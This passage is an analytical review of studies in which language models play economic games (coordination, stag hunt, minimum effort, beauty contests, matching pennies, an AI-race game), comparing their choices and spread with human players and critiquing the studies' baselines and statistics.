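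*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2023) found that GPT-4, when paired with a program that alternated between the two options, mostly kept choosing its own favourite instead of learning to alternate. A player who always does that matches the program in only half the rounds and earns 50 points. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's moves, it soon did so correctly, so it had recognised the pattern. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate as well. The same prompt also improved its coordination with human players.

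This is an early case of the gap between beliefs and actions that Sobotka and colleagues later found in other models. It is now mainly of historical interest, because reasoning models usually make such predictions without a special prompt. The model also has some information about its partner, since each round shows what the partner did in the last one.

The same is true of the coordination results in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Its 25 models, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched their partners in 62% to 85% of rounds. The paper concludes that models from different companies coordinate about equally well, but the figure is hard to interpret:

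- It combines two versions each of Battle of the Sexes and the stag hunt with a focal-point game and matching pennies. In matching pennies one player wins by not matching, so a high rate there isn't a success.
- The nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, with one trial for each combination of game and program. In the coordination games, these programs always choose one option, always choose the other, or alternate.

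Over ten rounds, a player who copies the program's last move would match 95% of the time against each of the constant programs and 5% of the time against the alternating one. The average is 65%, which is within the range of the 25 models' rates. The models may have similar rates only because they react to past moves in similarly simple ways.

Aharon and colleagues tested a one-shot game with a conflict of interest, in which two players divide disks on a board. Each player assigns every disk to herself or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired gpt-oss's choices with recorded choices of university students.

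| Model | Model's average payoff | Student's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |

The larger model earned no more than the smaller one, but its partners earned far more because the two sides claimed the same disk less often. A simple program that gives each disk to the closer player did about as well, and a model could follow that rule without considering who its partner is, so we can't conclude that the larger model understood the students better. Here too, higher reasoning effort did not improve the results.

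### Copies that know they face copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, told 13 models that the other player was running the same model. The copies played once, without communicating, in games with 2 to 10 actions. Each copy gave a probability for every action. Sinishaw and colleagues compared the resulting joint payoff with a baseline, the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. For results above the baseline,

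score = (joint payoff − baseline) / (best joint payoff − baseline)

A score of 1 is the best possible outcome and 0 is the baseline. A similar formula scores results below the baseline, with −1 for the worst outcome.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026, did best. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four. The other 11 models, which have 1 to 14 billion parameters, varied widely. For example, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that models can partly exploit knowing that they are playing a copy of themselves, mainly in games where they need to match the copy's choice.

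The baseline is too low to support that conclusion for most of the models. In pure coordination with ten options, the copies in the earlier example, which choose their favourite 70% of the time, would score 0.44 without knowing anything about their partner. In the stag hunt with the payoffs given above, the baseline is both players hunting hares, and two players who each flip a coin would score 0.13. Sinishaw and colleagues changed the order of the actions between trials to control for a preference for the first one. But in pure coordination, two copies that always take the first action would still match if both saw the same order. The experiment also has no condition in which the models face a different partner or no partner, so we can't tell how much knowing that they faced a copy contributed.

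Games that reward different choices are more informative, because a shared habit can't produce a perfect score in them. Two copies that use the same probabilities and choose independently can differ at most as often as random players do. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, far worse than random play, because their copies kept choosing the same action. But Gemini averaged 1.00 over all the scored games with six actions, including those that reward different choices, which is possible only if its two copies behaved differently.

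Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies have no player number to break the tie, but also describe querying the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action and Player 2 the second" would solve the problem if both copies used it. This may be the clearest sign of coordination in the study, since each copy's choice works only if the other follows the same rule. Removing the player numbers would show whether Gemini depends on them.

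Some models did poorly at Battle of the Sexes, as GPT-4 had. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.88. In the paper's example of the game, where a match gives 3 to one player and 2 to the other, that score would mean that the copies matched only about 6% of the time. Most likely, each copy chose the option that would give it the higher payoff if they matched.

Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three copies each, most of the smaller models fell below the baseline once there were three actions to choose from. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two strongest models in these games because of the cost, so it isn't clear whether those models would also have fallen below the baseline.

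### Ten players and the lowest effort

A single cautious player does more harm to the group in the minimum-effort game than in any of the other games. People usually end up at low effort, and Kumar and colleagues put the human average at about 3 to 4 after five to ten rounds. They had 41 openly available models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play the game in groups of ten for five rounds.

The models did much better than people, and 64% of the results were close to the best outcome, in which everyone chooses 10. That was the highest share among the six games in the study. In a game about taking tokens from a shared pool, only 0.5% were close to the best outcome.

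The prompt made the task easier because it included a sentence saying that the best outcome for everyone is if all players choose 10, which made 10 a focal point. A second version omitted that sentence but still described the challenge as coordinating on a high effort. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between the two versions over all six games, which is unsurprising if both encouraged high effort.

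Asking models to consider the other players' thinking moved them slightly closer to the best outcome, but asking them to reason step by step did not. Both estimates combine all six games, so they don't show how either prompt affected effort.

Some of the models that chose the highest efforts may not have been coordinating. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B chose efforts of 9.9 to 10, but they also took 9.5 to 10 tokens each from the shared pool, where the limit was 10 and taking nothing was best for the group. In a third game, they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round when 1.25 would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models default to extreme choices whatever the game. With that habit, ten copies of a model reach the best outcome in the minimum-effort game but also nearly empty the shared pool.

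## Do models depart from equilibrium in the ways people do?

Copies of a language model match one another easily because they tend to make the same choice. People vary more, so a group of copies can resemble a group of people in one respect and differ in another. There are three kinds of likeness to check:

- **The same average.** The models' choices average about the same as people's.
- **The same spread.** The choices vary across copies as much as they vary across people, and in the same pattern.
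- **The same response.** When the payoffs or rules change, the models' choices change as people's do.

Suppose ten people play a beauty contest with p = 2/3 and guess 10, 20, 22, 25, 33, 33, 40, 50, 60 and 77. They average 37, about the same as Nagel's subjects. Ten copies of a model that all guess 37 have the same average, but an eleventh player could beat them much more easily. Any whole number from 9 to 36 would win against the copies, while only 23 and 24 would win outright against the people.

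A model can match people's average guess at one value of p without reacting as they do when p changes. Llama 3.1 8B's average guess was close to that of Nagel's subjects at p = 2/3, but unlike theirs, it rose when p was lowered to 1/2.

### Fifteen studies, few sizes

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) lists 15 studies of language models in bargaining, cooperation and coordination games, beauty contests, markets and auctions. Teo finds that models are usually fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, and he calls the direction of these differences strikingly consistent.

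The results are less consistent on how models depart from equilibrium. Models depart further than people in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating moves a player away from equilibrium, but less far in beauty contests, where guessing low moves a player toward it. In second-price auctions, most of the standard models bid too low, whereas people bid too high. Teo reports that two of the 15 studies had no human participants and that another measured how people play against models.

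Teo relied mainly on abstracts, so he could seldom tell how large the differences between models and people were. The only figure he could verify for cooperation was that GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. The full papers contain more numbers, but the studies measure different things and take their human data from different kinds of sources, so Teo concludes that nobody can yet combine them into an overall estimate.

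He also proposes an explanation for the differences:

person's choice = standard solution + δ

model's choice = standard solution

Here δ (delta) is the systematic deviation that occurs because people can't do the full calculation. Teo argues that a model doesn't deviate this way in well-known games because it reproduces the solution from its training text. The beauty contest is a poor test of this claim because Teo lets a level-k prediction count as the standard solution where equilibrium is implausible. Nearly any guess fits the prediction for some level.

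### Six sizes of one model

Teo's beauty-contest experiment, in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players*, used the same six Qwen 2.5 models as his public goods game, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described a single contest with 18 players and p = 0.6667, and Teo collected 30 guesses per condition. His full design varies four other settings:

- temperature, from 0.2 to 1.3;
- quantisation, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save memory, at four or eight bits each;
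- instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, compared with a base model that only continues text;
- framing, with neutral, cooperative and competitive descriptions of the game.

However, the paper prints only one wording of the beauty contest, and its estimates of each setting's separate effect come from the public goods game. In that game, instruction tuning had the largest effect on first contributions, while quantisation and framing had no significant effect on average.

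In the beauty contest, Teo reports that larger models guessed lower, except for the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion model guessed about 0.9 at four-bit precision, 44.5 at eight-bit and 39.2 at sixteen-bit. Teo reasonably treats the guess near 0 as an artefact of compression, but a researcher who tested only the four-bit version might have reported near-equilibrium play. The 32-billion model, the largest, did not reason the most deeply: it guessed 44.44 at every temperature, less than a third of a step below 50.

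The evidence that reasoning depth rises with model size is weak. Teo reports a p-value of 0.042, which is the 1-in-24 chance that four sizes in random order would fall in exactly descending order, but he had already excluded the two sizes that didn't fit. If a researcher can drop any two of six sizes, a random order leaves four in descending order 29% of the time.

His evidence about the spread of guesses is stronger. At a temperature of 0.7, each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, while people's guesses covered several levels of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model's guesses hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. GPT-4's choices in the 11–20 game were just as uniform.

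### What temperature changes

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Changing the temperature from 1 to T changes these probabilities as follows:

new probability is proportional to (original probability)^(1/T)

Suppose a model gives its guess as a single token, and at a temperature of 1 it guesses 33 with probability 90%, 22 with 6% and 50 with 4%. At a temperature of 2, these probabilities become 68%, 18% and 14%. At 0.5, the model guesses 33 more than 99% of the time. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the probabilities, so 33 is the most common guess at every temperature.

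People in a group reason to different depths. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* fits the cognitive hierarchy model to the average guess of Nagel's subjects and gets τ = 1.12. Under that fit, 33% of players pick at random, 37% guess 33.3, 20% guess about 27 and the rest guess about 25. Raising a language model's temperature makes its less likely answers more common, but those answers needn't be the numbers that people at other levels would choose.

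Teo goes further and hypothesizes that temperature cannot produce guesses at several levels at once. This doesn't follow from the formula, since the imaginary model above guesses at three levels and raising its temperature makes the mixture more even. The hypothesis holds only for a model that starts with nearly all its probability on one number, as the 32-billion-parameter model seems to have done. Raising that model's temperature didn't widen the spread of its guesses.

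The evidence that temperature widens the spread comes from the public goods game, where all the settings together explained only 15% of the variation in first-round spread and no combination of them reproduced the human distribution. For the beauty contest, Teo shows the distribution of guesses at only one temperature. His results suggest that temperature is a poor substitute for different players, but they don't rule out that it could produce a human-like mixture.

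Combining models with different sizes and settings worked better, raising Teo's measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But two groups can have the same spread and very different mixtures of reasoning levels. For example, adding the compressed 3-billion-parameter model's guesses near 0 would widen the spread without making the group's guesses more like people's.

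### Whole sequences of choices

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people with models in a multi-round game about two companies racing to develop AI. In each round, both companies choose Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe moves a company forward faster and pays more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, and the company in front wins a prize of 100. But the more often the winner chose Unsafe, the more likely it is to lose everything, including the prize.

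The researchers sorted 341 people into four groups, using features such as their first move and how closely they followed their opponent. They then assigned each model's races to the most similar group.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Catch-up players | Persisters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 3% | 12% |
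| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average and was the only model to appear in all four groups. A finer analysis of the first five rounds found 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. But 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's races fitted none of the patterns, so it came close to the human average partly by playing sequences that were uncommon among people.

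The finer analysis makes people look somewhat more diverse than they are. It included 340 people but only 60 races per model, and a pattern needed at least 15 similar races to count. So a pattern that 5% of people used could qualify on its own, but one that a single model used in 20% of its races could not. This bias is too small to explain why all 60 of Opus 5's races fell into two patterns. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

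The opponent's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, with 48% of the total weight for people and 51% for Sonnet 5. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was how far ahead or behind it was. GPT-5.4-nano had no single strong predictor, although its average rate of Unsafe choices was the closest to people's. Sonnet 5 may therefore respond more like a person than GPT-5.4-nano does, even though it chose Unsafe less than half as often as people did. However, the weights don't show whether Sonnet 5 responds in the same direction as people.

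*Not Yet* (2026) found similarly narrow play in Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a fixed supply among several battlefields and win those where they commit more than the opponent. In one tournament, 88.8% of the models' allocations ended in 0, 1 or 2, and 36.7% ended in 1. A number ending in 1 narrowly beats the round number below it, so choosing one may reflect one step of reasoning. But if most models take the same step, an opponent can beat them by committing one more unit. People's allocations were less concentrated on these digits, and people outperformed the models.

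### When equilibrium requires randomising

In matching pennies, one player wins if the two players' choices match and the other wins if they differ, so each has to be unpredictable. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses a version from a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which one of the prizes for matching is much larger than the others.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
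|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

In equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other has no reason to prefer either option. Row should play Top half the time whether Row's prize is $20, $40 or $80, because the prize doesn't affect Column's payoffs. When the prize is $80, Column should play Left only one time in eight, so that both of Row's options earn $18.75 on average.

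People don't play this way. With the largest prize, 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects in Row's position chose Top. Foster tested three openly available models, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and three commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, so they departed from equilibrium in the same direction as people and by almost the same amount.

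This counts against Teo's idea that models give the standard solution when they know it. Foster read a sample of replies from the games with the two larger prizes. In all 28 from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single option. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then chose Top because it had to pick one.

Models that choose Top, like people who do, may be making the best response to a reasonable belief about Column. A level-1 player would expect to earn $45 on average from Top and $15 from Bottom. Top is the better choice whenever Column plays Left more than 12.5% of the time, and GPT-6 Luna played Left 23.1% of the time as Column.

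The models resemble people less when the prize is $20. The game is then symmetric, and Row should choose each option half the time. The models' overall shares were close to half because Foster listed each option first in half the prompts, and the models almost always chose the first option instead of randomizing. Gemma chose it in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96% of the time.

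Foster notes that in laboratory games, the overall frequencies of a group's choices often approach equilibrium even though individuals depart from it. This can happen without anyone randomizing properly, because one person's habits can offset another's. Copies of a model usually share the same habits, so their departures are less likely to cancel out.

Higher temperature didn't solve the problem because it moved each model's choices toward 50%, which is right for Row but wrong for Column when the prize is $40 or $80. Foster also removed the opponent and told the models to choose one letter with a given probability, such as 75%, and the other letter otherwise. When Qwen and Gemma reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, each chose the likelier letter in all 3,840 replies. People tend to err differently in such tasks. Even when they would do better by always choosing the likelier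 option, they choose each option about as often as its probability, a habit that would have given roughly the right answer here.

The models made a different error when they were shown their earlier choices. In runs of ten decisions at 50%, all 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Independent coin flips would produce this in about 12 of 48.

Giving the models a tool that draws random numbers reduced their average error in this task from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, the models could choose whether to use the tool. Haiku nearly always did and came close to equilibrium. Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions with the two larger prizes and kept choosing Top. Even with the tool available, an opponent could earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. The models therefore fail to randomize partly because they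 have trouble doing so without a tool, and partly because of the strategies they choose.

### Passing for a random person

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that GPT-4's behaviour is statistically indistinguishable from a random person's. They had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 play six games 30 times in each role and compared the results with those of 88,595 people, mostly students. The games involve sharing money, trust, risk, contributing to a public good and cooperation, and none is a guessing game.

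For each comparison, the researchers randomly drew one choice by a model and one by a person, then checked which was more common among people. The table averages the results over all the games.

| Player compared with a random person | More typical | Equally typical | Less typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
| Another random person | 39.5% | 21.1% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 24.7% | 45.3% |

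By this measure, GPT-4 seems more human than people do. But the test rewards typical choices and doesn't require variety. Mei and colleagues point out that a model can't lose if it always makes the most common human choice. Suppose 50% of people choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model that always chooses A would be more typical than a randomly chosen person half the time and equally typical the other half. A second randomly chosen person would be less typical than the first 31% of the time.

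In the same study, the models' choices were also more concentrated than people's, so its data don't conflict with the findings about spread. The University of Michigan's account of the study also describes ChatGPT's preferences as much narrower than the human range. GPT-4 did not pass in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma it cooperated in the first round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people, and its choice was the more typical one in only 3.8% of comparisons. However, in every session where GPT-4 had cooperated and its opponent had defected, it switched to defecting, as most people did.

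In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with five families of models and also compared the distribution of each model's choices directly with people's. Llama 3.1 405B did best on typicality, choosing more typically than a random person in 46.4% of comparisons. Yet no model's distribution closely matched people's. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 came closest, probably because its choices varied more. Mei and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 less typical than a random person, so a model can do badly on typicality and still come closest to people's distribution.

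It is also unclear how much spread we should expect from one model. As Mei and colleagues note, the human data mostly contain one choice per person, while a model's data contain many choices from the same model. In the equivalent human experiment, one person would answer the same question 30 times with no memory of earlier answers, and that person might be just as consistent. A narrow spread is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from an individual person, but it is a serious problem for a researcher who uses copies of one model to represent a population.
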